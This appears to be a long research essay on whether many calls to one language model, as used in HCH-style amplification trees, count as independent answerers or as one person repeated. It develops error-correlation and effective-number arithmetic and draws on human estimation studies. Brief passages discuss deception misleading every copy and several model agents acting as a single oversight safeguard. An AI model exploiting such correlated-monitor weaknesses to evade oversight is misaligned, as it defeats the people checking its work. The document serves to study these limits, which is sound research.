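# Is a language model one person or a mixture of many for amplification purposes?

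## What HCH is, and why copies of one person may share its mistakes

In AI safety research, amplification means putting many questions to one reasoner and combining the replies to get better answers than that reasoner could give alone. The best-known scheme is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an idealised tree in which a person answers a question with help from copies of the same person, who can consult copies in turn. Nobody can copy a person, so the systems people build along these lines use a language model at every point in the tree. Unlike a person, who has one mind and one education, a language model has learned from text by a very large number of people. Its copies might therefore be like one person repeated many times, or more like a crowd.

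### Amplification and the tree

*Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2019) describes the general problem. A person is given a question Q, a time limit and a system A that answers questions. They may ask A anything and use any other tools they have, and their answer when time runs out counts as the answer of the amplified system, A⁺. The amplification works if A⁺ is better than A. A⁺ will also be slower and use more resources, which Christiano accepts from the start.

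His worked example has a limit of twenty seconds. The question is whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, and A, asked directly, doesn't know. So the person asks A three smaller questions:

- How do you quantify solubility in water? (By how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water.)
- How much table salt dissolves in a litre? (360 grams.)
- How much sugar dissolves in a litre? (2 kilograms.)

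The person then replies that sugar is about six times more soluble than salt. None of A's three replies contained that comparison.

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018; first published in January 2016) explains HCH by imagining a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine perfectly imitates how Hugh would answer if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. In the solubility tree, the copy who receives the sugar question can work out the figure without remembering it, by asking other copies how confectioners make syrup.

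Readers of the post asked how such a tree ever stops. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, no copy does any work. The commenter Vaniver gave the usual answer, that Hugh replies directly when he can and otherwise splits the question into smaller ones until the pieces are easy. Christiano conceded that if the chain of questions never ends, the definition doesn't pick out a single answer. Several answers are then self-consistent, and some may be bad.

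A real tree can also make only a limited number of calls. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research organisation that studied such schemes, starts with an algorithm that may call a worker at most n times, for fifteen minutes each. With one call, the algorithm can solve only what the worker can solve in fifteen minutes. With more, each worker can leave notes for a successor, or hand parts of the task to further workers along with a share of the remaining calls. HCH is the limiting case of handing out parts this way, with no cap on n.

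### Putting a model in the person's place

Christiano's post includes a version that someone could build. Given a prediction algorithm P, he defines HCHᴾ as P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. This differs from P's prediction of what the perfect tree would say, because the human P is predicting has had help only from answers that P produced, so P's weaknesses enter at every layer. HCHᴾ can be no more capable than P, and Christiano guessed that it would probably be less capable. Rafael Harth commented on the post that reaching HCHᴾ exactly would take infinitely many rounds of training, so any real system is an approximation.

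Model-based HCH removes the human whom P was supposed to predict, so each node of the tree is a language model answering the question it is given. Systems with this structure now exist. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) stores a long input in a programming environment outside the model. Before answering, the model can inspect the input with code and send subquestions to further model runs. The method did well on long documents and on general reasoning. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) presents the mechanism in its simplest form. When the model writes a marker that opens a subquestion, the software pauses the parent run, runs the same model on the subquestion alone, appends the answer to the parent's text and discards the intermediate work. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the same arrangement, in which the running instance has access only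 to its own part of the computation.

Two subquestions under the same parent can influence each other only through what the parent writes. If their answers contain the same mistake, it came from the parent's wording or from the model itself.

A *call* is one separate query to a model, with no memory of other calls. Developers first train a language model to predict text across an enormous collection of writing, which gives a *base model*. They then apply *post-training*, which turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. To write an answer, the software draws each next piece of text from probabilities that the model supplies, so two calls with the same question can return different replies. A high *temperature* setting gives varied answers, and a temperature near zero gives the most likely continuation almost every time. A *persona* is a character, real or invented, whose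 way of writing and thinking a model can reproduce, such as a country doctor or a contracts lawyer. On the simulator view, a model is a general engine for producing such characters and has no single character of its own.

### What groups of people have that one person lacks

AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016) lists ways that groups outperform individuals on mental tasks. The simplest is that more people can do more work, as when ten therapists see ten times as many patients as one. Groups also combine different expertise, so a hospital can treat far more kinds of illness than any doctor in it. Individual errors can cancel out when guesses are averaged. In a 1924 study by Gordon, the average of many people's guesses at an object's weight was more accurate than individual guesses, and larger groups did better. Group members also challenge one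 another's ideas. In 1932, Shaw compared four-person groups with individuals on reasoning problems. On the two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and most were rejected by someone other than the person who had proposed them.

The evidence is old and somewhat uneven, and AI Impacts calls its review preliminary. In a 1952 study by Taylor and Faust, groups beat individuals at twenty questions, but groups of four did no better than pairs. In 1938, Thorndike found that groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but worse at making them. Still, the list is good enough that we can ask how much of each item would remain if every member of the group were the same person.

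Copies of one person can provide all the extra labor of a group, but only some of its range of expertise. A hundred copies of Hugh can read a hundred documents in the time he needs for one. They can also take different jobs, read different material, and explain what they work out to each other. But no copy starts with ten years of medical experience that the others lack, and a copy who exists for a day will not acquire it.

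Averaging the answers of many copies of one person reduces the errors that vary between copies, but not the errors they share. Suppose an ox weighs 500 kilograms, and Hugh tends to guess 440, give or take 40. The average of a hundred copies' guesses will land within a few kilograms of 440, which is still about 60 too low. In a tree of model calls, *call noise* is the error that differs from call to call, and *shared error* is the error that every call to the same model repeats.

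When one copy of Hugh checks another's work, he will notice a slip such as a misread digit. But if a suggestion seems sound to Hugh because of something he has never learned, it will seem just as sound to the copy who checks it.

One item on the list may even favour copies. Woolley and colleagues found in 2010 that groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and that this had more to do with how well members coordinated than with how intelligent they were. Copies of one person share a vocabulary, assumptions and a purpose, so they waste little effort on misunderstanding or rivalry.

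### The homogeneity objection

The homogeneity objection is that a team of copies lacks the differences in knowledge, outlook and error that make groups better than individuals. A copy who knows that a fact is missing can look it up, so shared ignorance is a smaller problem than a shared mistake that no copy has reason to suspect.

Christiano's solubility example shows how copies of one person can share a blind spot. The conclusion that sugar is six times more soluble than salt depends on the answer to the first subquestion, which defined solubility as the weight dissolved. Chemists often count in moles instead, a mole being a fixed number of particles. In the example, 360 grams of salt is about 6.2 moles and 2 kilograms of sugar is about 5.8, so salt is slightly more soluble by that measure. A chemist would have asked which measure the questioner wanted. If Hugh has only ever thought in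 grams, every copy will give the same answer to the first subquestion, a copy who reviews the tree will approve it, and a vote among a thousand copies will be unanimous. An outsider could take that vote as strong confirmation, but it provides none because every copy has the same blind spot.

A larger tree makes this worse. Ought points out that the chance of a failed call somewhere grows with the number of calls, and that a mistake by the person at the top spoils the whole answer. If a tree has a hundred necessary steps, each with an independent 1% chance of failing, it fails about 63% of the time. The standard engineering remedy is to run each step three times and take the majority answer. If the three runs err independently, the failure rate drops to about 0.03% per step and about 3% for the whole tree. If they always err together, the tree still fails about 63% of the time. A large tree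 needs redundancy more than a small one does, but redundancy cannot correct errors that every copy shares. Deception poses much the same problem, since an argument clever enough to mislead Hugh will mislead every copy who reads it.

Researchers now raise this objection about language models directly. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute examine plans to have AI systems do safety research. They argue that shared weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), data and training may make AI outputs more correlated than the work of human researchers. This is a tentative prediction. Someone who treats correlated results as separate pieces of evidence can reach a badly overconfident safety assessment, even when each individual result is correct. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) argues that the problem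 exists before any conversation starts, because instances of one model share its prior (the leanings it brings to a question). As a result, several agents that look like separate safeguards can act as a single one.

*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that teams of model agents amplify correlated errors, for example by overlooking similar security vulnerabilities in code. Running the agents again with different random seeds, which changes the random draws but not the model, brought no noticeable benefit. This suggests that outputs can vary in wording without varying in judgement. However, the agents worked together, so the result does not settle how alike isolated calls would be.

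### The reply from decomposition

Christiano offered HCH as the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", meaning the judgment of one human rather than a committee. The gain was to come from splitting questions up and from the amount of thought applied to them. Each copy in the tree thinks only briefly, so HCH is more like a bureaucracy of short-lived clerks than like one person thinking for a very long time, as enthusiasts sometimes describe it. The reply needs only the weaker claim that a large enough team of non-expert copies could match an expert.

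For some work this is quite believable. A buyer might consider 200 cities, each with 20 neighbourhoods, and care about 20 things, such as safety, price and whether the streets are pleasant to walk in. That makes 80,000 small checks, more than any buyer has time for, but many copies of the buyer could finish them in an afternoon. Other copies would then sum up each neighbourhood and compare the summaries in pairs until one was left. No step needs a talent that the buyer lacks. It helps that the copies are the same, because the buyer wants their own taste applied to every check and would get little from a stranger's. Ought uses a simpler case, the product of 351 and 5019, where one worker asks others for partial products such as 300 times 5019 and adds them up. Vaniver's example was a mathematical conjecture, which one copy reduces to three lemmas (smaller results that together would prove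 it) for others to attempt.

A single copy can do each step of these tasks and see how the steps fit together. This is not true of several other kinds of work.

Some ideas are too large for any single copy to understand. Christiano's example is a good textbook on general relativity, written by copies of someone who works for one day and has never encountered calculus. No copy could come to understand the theory in a day, so the understanding would have to be spread over many copies who still write correct sentences about it, which Christiano says "sounds like a hard problem". But when the commenter cousin_it asked under his HCH post what ten levels of copies could do, with ten questions and one day each, Christiano estimated that they could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if copies could also pass each other references to material without reading it all. He added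 that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree holds about 1.1 billion working days, or some three million years. cousin_it was not persuaded, because one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

Other skills cannot be broken into steps. Someone who grew up with two languages can hear that a translation is wrong without being able to say how. When a tree splits the sentence into pieces, the copies can no longer use that intuition and have to rely on a dictionary.

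Copies of one person may also share poor judgement about whom to trust. Someone who cannot tell a real expert from a confident fraud usually cannot tell who else could, so a copy given the question will have the same gap. The same problem affects how the original question is framed, as the grams and moles example shows. More copies and more time do little to fix either problem, but one person with a different education might correct it in a minute.

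So the reply holds to the extent that important questions split into manageable parts, an assumption known as factored cognition. People who have argued about HCH for years still disagree about how far they do. Where the assumption fails, the homogeneity objection stands, and it matters a good deal whether the copies really are copies of one mind. Anyone who builds such a tree, or has to decide whether to rely on one, therefore needs to know how many people a set of model calls is equivalent to, which may depend on the job. A hundred calls may do the work of a hundred readers when there are a hundred documents to read, but be equivalent to little more than one adviser when the question is whether a plan is sound. For judgements like the latter, the useful figure is the *effective number*, which is the number of fully independent answerers who would together be as accurate as the calls.

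## How to count the independent people in a set of copies

A hundred copies of Hugh give widely varying guesses of the ox's weight, but almost all of them fall below the true 500 kilograms. Averaging works when errors offset one another. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) therefore defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors among the members of a crowd, rather than just spread among their estimates.

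Agreement can also mislead, because two excellent judges agree on nearly everything simply by being right, even if their rare mistakes are unrelated. To count the independent judges in a set of calls, we therefore need questions with known answers and a record of how far off each call was.

### The parts of an error

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, split the error of each answer into three parts. For call k on question j:

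error = μ + cⱼ + uⱼₖ

The overall bias, μ, is the model's average error over all questions. The term cⱼ is how much the model's average error on question j differs from μ. The call noise, uⱼₖ, is the remaining error in call k on that question. Every call on question j repeats μ and cⱼ, so their sum is the shared error on that question.

Suppose a model is guessing the weight of a 500-kilogram ox. Its guesses for many animals average 20 kilograms too low, and its guesses for this ox average another 40 too low. One call lands 15 kilograms above the model's average for the ox, so it returns 500 − 20 − 40 + 15 = 455. The next call may return 430, but it has the same 60-kilogram bias.

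Averaging reduces only the call noise. Let A be the variance of cⱼ across questions (the average of its squared values, since cⱼ averages zero), and let B be the average variance of the call noise. If the calls are independent once the question is given, the mean of N calls has an expected squared error of μ² + A + B/N. As N grows, B/N approaches zero, but μ² + A remains. Taking the median does not remove the shared error either, because an error common to every answer shifts the median by the same amount. Reducing that error requires either information from outside the answers, such as a set of solved questions that reveals the bias, or different answerers.

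### The effective number

The error correlation ρ is A/(A + B), the share of the variation in error that comes from the questions rather than the individual calls. Isolated calls do not influence each other, but their errors correlate across questions because any two calls on question j share the same cⱼ.

The effective number follows in a few lines. Write V for A + B, the variance of a single call's error. Then A is ρV and B is (1 − ρ)V, and the mean of N calls has variance

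ρV + (1 − ρ)V/N = V × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N.

The mean of M fully independent answerers, each as accurate as one call, has variance V/M. The two are equal when

M = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Survey statisticians use the same formula when they interview several people from one household, because those people provide less information than the same number of strangers would. As N grows, M approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

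*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) uses the example of eight attempts at a mathematics problem with ρ = 0.3. The divisor is 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1, so the eight calls are worth about 2.6 independent answerers. Increasing the number of calls to 100 would raise that figure only to 3.3.

| Error correlation | 3 calls | 8 calls | 100 calls | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 | 100 | none |
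| 0.1 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The bottom row is plausible, since Fortuna and Bertalanič measured a median correlation of about 0.9 for small models on rough numerical estimates. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed the general result in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*: a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. They called the upper limits "remarkably low".

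The effective number does not depend on μ. The imaginary independent answerers share the model's overall bias, so a set of calls can have a high effective number and still be badly wrong in one direction.

More noise also raises the effective number, even though it makes the team's average less accurate. Suppose μ is zero and A and B are both 900, so the correlation ρ is 0.5 and eight calls count as 1.8 answerers. Their average is typically off by about 32 kilograms. If someone raises the temperature until B triples, ρ falls to 0.25 and the eight calls count as 2.9 answerers, but their average is typically off by about 35 kilograms. The effective number rises because it compares the team with one of its own members, and the members have become worse. For this reason, Fortuna and Bertalanič credit a change with reducing shared error only if A falls and the team's answers improve.

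Finally, ρ describes a model on a particular set of questions. You can't estimate it from one question at a time, because you have to compare questions to see whether attempts succeed together on some and fail together on others. Nitarach estimated it from the number of correct votes among N attempts at a single question. This method takes both the accuracy and the agreement from the same votes, so the terms cancel and the estimate is always −1/(N − 1), however the votes fell. That gives the paper's values of −0.5 for three attempts and −0.143 for eight. All 19 estimates were therefore negative, and they don't support Nitarach's conclusion that the attempts' errors were already about as unrelated as they could be.

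### Voting on right-or-wrong answers

When an answer is simply right or wrong, the usual way to combine calls is a majority vote, since there are no overestimates and underestimates to offset each other. Suppose each of three calls is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If the three calls are always right or wrong together, the majority is right 60% of the time, so paying for three calls gives no more accuracy than paying for one.

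Between these extremes, ρ alone does not determine the answer, because it describes pairs of calls, and a vote of three also depends on how often all three are right at once. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, handles this with a standard assumption called the beta mixture. Each question has its own probability π that a call will answer it correctly. Given π, the calls are independent, like repeated tosses of the same bent coin. Across questions, π follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If ρ is near 0, π is nearly the same for every question, and if ρ is near 1, π is close to either 0 or 1 for almost every question. Zhang applies the model to stock recommendations from three different language models, and *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies it to several lines of reasoning on one question.

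If each call is right with average probability p, Zhang's formula for the accuracy of a majority of three is

p × (p + ρ(1 − p)) × (3 − 2p + ρ(2p − 1))/(1 + ρ).

With p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.5, this comes to 0.6 × 0.8 × 1.9/1.5, or 60.8%. The vote gains less than one percentage point over a single call, compared with nearly five if the calls were independent. Unlike the figures for ρ = 0 and ρ = 1, the 60.8% depends on the beta curve, and Zhang does not test whether that curve fits.

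Adding voters does little to improve accuracy. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) proves that, under the same kind of mixture, a majority vote among an unlimited number of voters is more accurate than one voter but can still be wrong. In the example above, the limit is 61.6%, whereas 101 independent voters with the same individual accuracy would be right about 98% of the time.

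The limit is low because voting strengthens whichever answer is already more common. If calls answer a question correctly 70% of the time, a majority of three is correct 78% of the time. If they answer correctly 30% of the time, the majority is correct only 22% of the time, and adding more votes lowers that further.

Voting works better on questions with many possible answers, since the right answer only has to be the most common one. If a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, a vote over many attempts can still pick the right answer, provided the wrong attempts scatter over dozens of different numbers. The vote will pick a wrong answer if 40% of all attempts land on the same wrong number.

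### When one right answer is enough

Some tasks come with a reliable checker, such as a test suite for a program or proof-checking software for a proof. The calls then need to produce only one right answer, because the checker can identify it. The relevant measure is *coverage*, the share of questions on which at least one answer in the set is right.

Coverage responds to correlation quite differently from voting. The table keeps p at 60% and uses the beta mixture for the middle row.

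| Error correlation | Majority of three is right | Majority of a very large number is right | At least one of three is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.8% | nearly 100% | 93.6% |
| 0.5 | 60.8% | 61.6% | 77.6% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second and third calls add 0.8 points to the vote's accuracy and 17.6 points to coverage. A hundred calls would raise coverage to about 97%. That figure is probably too high for real models, because under the beta curve every question has at least a small chance of a right answer, while a real model may never get some questions right.

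The better system for voting can be the worse one for search. Suppose system X answers half of all questions correctly 90% of the time and never gets the other half right, while system Y answers every question correctly 30% of the time and otherwise gives the same tempting wrong answer. Over nine calls, X's majority vote is correct on about 50% of questions, and its coverage is also about 50%. Y's vote is correct on only about 10%, but its coverage is 96%. Y is therefore much better than X if a checker is available, but nearly useless otherwise.

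Nitarach's results suggest that this gap matters in practice. In a competition with 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems, a vote among eight attempts by the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 39.3 on average over 21 runs, and 42 at best. The organisers reported that the same model found at least one right answer on about 45.5 problems when given twenty attempts at each, and on about 49 when given a hundred. Nitarach attributes the difference to wrong answers outvoting right ones, but some of it must come from comparing eight attempts with twenty, so the true loss from voting is uncertain. Running code to test each candidate answer against the problem's conditions might recover part of that loss, but Nitarach did not try this.

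How accurate a set of calls must be depends on its job in the tree. If the calls estimate a cost, their errors should fall on both sides of the truth so that averaging cancels them. If they judge whether a plan is sound, they must be right more often than not on that particular plan, however good their average record. If they search for a proof, they can fail almost every time, as long as one succeeds. The effective number describes averaging exactly, but it is only a rough guide to voting and a poor guide to coverage.

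### What one person's repeated guesses are worth

Vul and Pashler ran this experiment on people in *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008). They asked participants eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then asked for a second, different guess either immediately or three weeks later. The average of the two guesses had a squared error about 8% lower than the first guess when the second came immediately, and about 18% lower when it came three weeks later.

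*Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment with students in a preregistered study. The average again beat either guess alone. Its gain over the first guess was about 8% without a delay between guesses and 10% with one, which is not a significant difference. The delay did increase the gain over the second guess.

Asking another person usually improves an estimate far more than asking the same person again. *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* reports a survey in which about 6,900 people guessed the distance from Paris to Moscow twice. The typical first guess was 918 kilometres out. Averaging it with a stranger's guess removed about 200 kilometres of error, while averaging it with the same person's second guess removed between 2 and 13 kilometres. One way of taking the average made the result slightly worse. The survey asked only this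 one question, and the best evidence comes from a much larger set of guesses.

Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed 1.2 million entries to a Dutch casino chain's guessing competitions. In the last weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, visitors guessed how many small objects were in a container, for a prize of €100,000. About 60,000 people a year guessed more than once, so the researchers could estimate how many different people's guesses must be averaged to be as accurate as the average of one person's guesses.

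They split the error of person i's guess number j much as the model's error was split above:

error = μ + uᵢ + vᵢⱼ

Here μ is the bias that the whole population has on this one question. The personal bias uᵢ is how far person i's usual guess lies from the population's, and its variance across people is τ². The noise vᵢⱼ changes from one guess to the next, with variance σ². (They measured errors on a logarithmic scale, so that guessing half the true number counts as much as guessing double.)

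An unlimited number of guesses from one person removes the noise but keeps the personal bias, leaving a squared error of μ² + τ². Averaging T different people reduces both, leaving μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T. These are equal when

T\*∞ = 1 + σ²/τ².

T\*∞ is thus the number of different people that one person is equivalent to if they can guess any number of times. It is again the ceiling 1/ρ, but ρ is now the correlation between two guesses by the same person, measured across people rather than across questions. T\*∞ is close to 1 for someone with strong fixed leanings and little noise.

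The simple estimates of T\*∞ ranged from 1.59 to 2.06, but players' later guesses were better than their earlier ones, which raised the estimates. When van Dolder and van den Assem put each person's guesses in random order to remove this learning, T\*∞ fell to between 1.46 and 1.57. Estimates from all the entries were lower still, from 1.36 to 1.45. Both of these lower ranges are under 2, so ten thousand guesses from one person were worth less than one guess each from two people. They also imply that the variance of personal bias was roughly two to three times that of the noise.

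A player's guesses were more independent when more time separated them. Two guesses entered at the same time had a correlation above 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for guesses several weeks apart. With learning removed, guesses typically more than six days apart gave a T\*∞ of 1.65 to 1.75, and the fitted limit for very long delays was 1.75 to 1.99. The players chose their own delays, so something other than time may explain part of the effect. They could also talk to each other, so some later guesses may include a friend's opinion.

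Different people are not fully independent either. In 2015 the casino crowd's typical guess (its geometric mean) was 86% too high, and neither kind of averaging could remove that error. T\*∞ counts people who share the population's ordinary biases, which is the right comparison when choosing between a tree of copies and a committee. T\*∞ would probably be lower for harder questions. The casino players all saw the same container and needed no special knowledge, whereas people judging a medical or legal question also differ in training, which adds to τ².

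The results are similar for questions with right or wrong answers. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Carragher and Hancock (2026) had 113 people judge three times whether each of 80 pairs of photographs showed the same person. Single answers were right 81.8% of the time. Combining three answers from one person raised this to 84.0%, and combining one answer each from three people raised it to 88.5%. People answered on a six-point confidence scale, and the study averaged their answers, which preserves more information than counting votes. In a second experiment with about a week between rounds, the combined scores were almost identical to those in the first.

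### From a repeated person to an exact copy

In HCH, each copy of Hugh starts with the same memories, mood and thoughts he had when he was copied. By contrast, a casino visitor who guesses again three weeks later has forgotten the first guess, has had three weeks of other experiences, and may stand in a different spot. These changes cause much of the variation between the visitor's guesses, and copies restarted from the same moment have none of them.

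Even guesses made in one sitting may vary more than copies' guesses would. A player who enters several guesses at once has a reason to spread them out, because a repeated number adds little to the chance of winning. Vul and Pashler asked for a different second guess. A copy of Hugh does not know what the other copies have answered, so he has no reason to avoid their number. However, a person who remembers a first guess may stay close to it, which would make their guesses vary less than copies' guesses. Nobody has measured which effect is larger in an exact copy, but the loss of all day-to-day variation probably has the largest effect.

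The human figure of about 1.4 to 1.6 therefore overstates the number of independent people that a tree of copied people is equivalent to when they all answer the same question. If a copy's answer depended only on its starting state and the wording of the question, σ² would be zero and T\*∞ would be exactly 1. A language model at a temperature near zero comes close to this.

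## What a model trained on many authors samples from

If calls to a model at ordinary temperatures vary the way one person's answers do from one occasion to the next, a hundred calls are worth little more than one adviser. They are worth far more if each call reproduces a different author's view, as the simplest theory of base models predicts.

### A weighted average of authors

A base model learns by assigning probabilities to the next piece of text in a passage. Training penalises it whenever the piece that actually came next had a low probability. Since a passage rarely identifies its author, the prediction with the lowest expected penalty gives each possible author a weight and averages what those authors would write next. A distribution built this way is a *mixture*:

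P(next | text) = w₁ × P₁(next | text) + w₂ × P₂(next | text) + …

Here Pᵢ describes how author i would continue the text, and wᵢ is the probability that author i wrote the text so far. The weights start at each author's share of the training text, so they reflect how much each author wrote, not how often that author was right. After each new sentence, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that its author would have written that sentence, then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

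Suppose surgeons belong to two equally common schools. When asked whether a certain knee injury needs an operation, members of the first school say "yes" 90% of the time, and members of the second say "yes" 10% of the time. A fresh call to the model answers "yes" with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%, even though hardly any surgeon is undecided.

If the question follows a sentence that is nine times as likely to come from the first school as from the second, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the probability of "yes" rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. A second such sentence raises the odds of the first school to 81 to 1 and the probability of "yes" to about 89%. Further sentences can't raise it above 90%, because members of the first school say "yes" 90% of the time.

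The model's own output shifts the weights in the same way, since each new piece becomes part of the text the model is continuing. If a single call answers the knee question and then a question about shoulders on which the two schools divide in the same proportions, its two answers will match 82% of the time. If separate calls answer the two questions, the answers will match only half the time. Most of the variety is therefore between calls, and a long text soon settles on one voice.

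This changes the arithmetic of the casino study. If every call draws a new author, personal bias (variance τ²) varies from call to call, just as the noise in one person's guesses (variance σ²) does. The average of N calls then has an expected squared error of

(population bias)² + (τ² + σ²)/N,

which is the figure for N different people. If the prompt pins down one author, that author's personal bias becomes shared error, and the figure is (population bias)² + τ² + σ²/N. The casino players' personal variance was two to three times their noise. Taking two and a half times, and no population bias, ten calls that all imitate one player would have about seven times the squared error of ten calls that each imitate a different one.

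### How close trained models come to the ideal

The ideal predictor is a mathematical construct, and a real network might not match it. Feder and Urbanke (2026) tested this in *Learning Source Structure* by training small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on artificial sequences for which they could calculate the ideal mixture prediction.

Their simplest source was much like the two schools. A coin came up heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with each bias equally likely, and the network had to infer which coin it was from the tosses so far. Training on only these two coins, rather than on coins of every possible bias, should have reduced prediction error by 2.290 bits over 256 tosses, and the measured reduction was 2.293 bits. Networks trained on a mixture of three more complicated families of sequence also came close to the ideal. *In-Context Learning Is Provably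 Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports a similar match for an even mixture of two families.

The match was worse when the structure was hard to detect. In one test, each sequence used its own secret code to combine two independent processes. After 1,024 symbols, two-layer networks still had an excess error of about 0.14 bits per symbol, compared with 0.038 for the ideal predictor. Eight-layer networks with more training reached 0.040. Authors are also a hidden structure, but a far messier one. Nobody can run the same test on a large language model, because nobody can calculate the ideal mixture for all human writing. The results make the mixture account only a reasonable first approximation for base models.

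Feder and Urbanke also tested the networks on sequences from outside the training families, where even the ideal predictor does badly. It can only choose the best fit among sources that are all wrong, and a longer sequence does not help. In one such test, its excess error was still 2.299 bits per symbol after 1,024 symbols, and the transformer's was 2.309. A language model would be in much the same position on a question that no author in its training data understood. Its answers might vary between calls, but the variation would reflect the different ways those authors were wrong.

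They also changed the source partway through a sequence. The networks, trained only on sequences with unchanging sources, kept using outdated evidence long after the change, almost exactly as the ideal predictor did. Real text contains dialogues and quotations, so a language model has been trained on changes of voice. Even so, a fresh call more reliably produces a different author than a long conversation that has already settled on one.

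Post-training changes the mixture considerably. When asked to think of a food, a base model spreads its probability over many dishes, while a post-trained model concentrates on far fewer. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found this pattern across several kinds of topic.

### What a shared prompt removes

The calls in a tree often begin with the same instructions. In the surgeons example, if those instructions contain two sentences typical of the first school, that school has 98.8% of the weight in every call. About one call in a hundred will then imitate the second school, instead of about half when the calls start from the bare question. The builder may have added the two sentences only to set a professional tone.

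Several measurements suggest that context narrows what a model samples from. *The Price of Format* (2025) found that language models gave the most varied answers to a bare description of the task. Adding the fixed layout of a chat reduced the variety, and so did a much lighter dialogue format. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) found that longer prompts produced less varied pictures in every image generator tested. *Chessformer* (2026) found that a model predicts a person's next chess move better when it also has the earlier positions, and suggests that these reveal what sort of player is moving. None of these studies measured whether errors became more correlated, which is what matters for a team, and a prompt can make answers sound alike without having that effect.

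The narrowing within a single answer is easier to observe. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next pieces of text at each point. It usually fell as an answer grew longer, in both base and post-trained models. The mixture account predicts this, but the branching factor also fell when the prompt was a string of random characters, with no author to identify. This weakens the support for the mixture account, since some of the narrowing seems to be a general tendency of models that continue their own output.

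More context can also widen the choice. Yang and colleagues found that extra information in a prompt sometimes raised the branching factor, as did an unexpected event in the middle of a task. Bayes' rule allows for this, because if a sentence typical of the first school of surgeons precedes one equally typical of the second, the weights return to 50% each. Detail reduces variety on average, but a prompt that presents both sides of a dispute can preserve it.

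### Slightly different Hughs

Calls to a model can differ from one another even if it was trained on only one author. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict only Hugh. Unless the training data reveals everything about him, several possible versions of Hugh will fit it, and the best prediction averages over them just as it would over authors. Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, worked out what this means for HCH in her November 2016 post *Predicting HCH using expert advice*.

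Taylor's example has two questions, a and b. Hugh would answer either 0 to a and 1 to b, or 1 to a and 0 to b, but the predictor has no evidence about which. For each question, it therefore treats 0 and 1 as equally likely. Hugh's real answers always sum to 1, but two separate predictions sum to 0 a quarter of the time and to 2 another quarter. Each prediction is as good as the evidence allows, yet together they can form a pair that no possible Hugh would give. Similarly, someone who asks a predicted person for their favourite colour in two separate calls may get two different colours.

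One remedy would be to check the predictions on several questions together. Taylor thought this would require more resources and help little with a large tree, where the answers to very many questions depend on one another, and gave up on predicting the true HCH this way. That leaves a tree of clones, each with a personality sampled separately from the predictor's uncertainty about the person.

Taylor thought such a tree would still be useful. If the predictor has plenty of information about Hugh, the clones differ only slightly, and people should generally be able to work with slightly different versions of themselves. Christiano agreed that the tree could be useful but was pessimistic about predicting the original tree faithfully. Taylor suggested majority votes among several clones to stop local mistakes from spreading. The post is tentative, and Taylor later added that its basic picture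 of the predictor's accuracy was "pretty sketchy", partly because it assumes ideal reasoning that no real system can carry out.

Uncertainty about Hugh can even improve estimates. The real Hugh tends to guess 440 kilograms for the 500-kilogram ox. If the predictor has learned only that he lives in a town and has seldom seen cattle, the possible Hughs might have usual guesses from 400 to 580, averaging 490. The mean of many calls would then be close to 490, which is better than Hugh's own guess. If the predictor also has a record of Hugh's past guesses, the mean will converge on 440. A builder who wants Hugh's own considered judgement, as Christiano did, should supply that record, but one who only needs the weight of the ox might do better to leave it out.

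A model trained on many authors can produce clones that differ much more than these Hughs. One call may answer the salt question in grams while another answers the sugar question in moles, so the parent would have to compare 360 with 5.8.

### Low temperature as a majority vote

If a model reproduces its authors' mixture faithfully, it also reproduces their mistakes at the rate they made them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that if every author is equally likely to answer any given question, sampling from the plain mixture never beats the best author, because the model's expected score is the average of the authors' scores. If three authors are right 70%, 60% and 20% of the time, the model is right 50% of the time.

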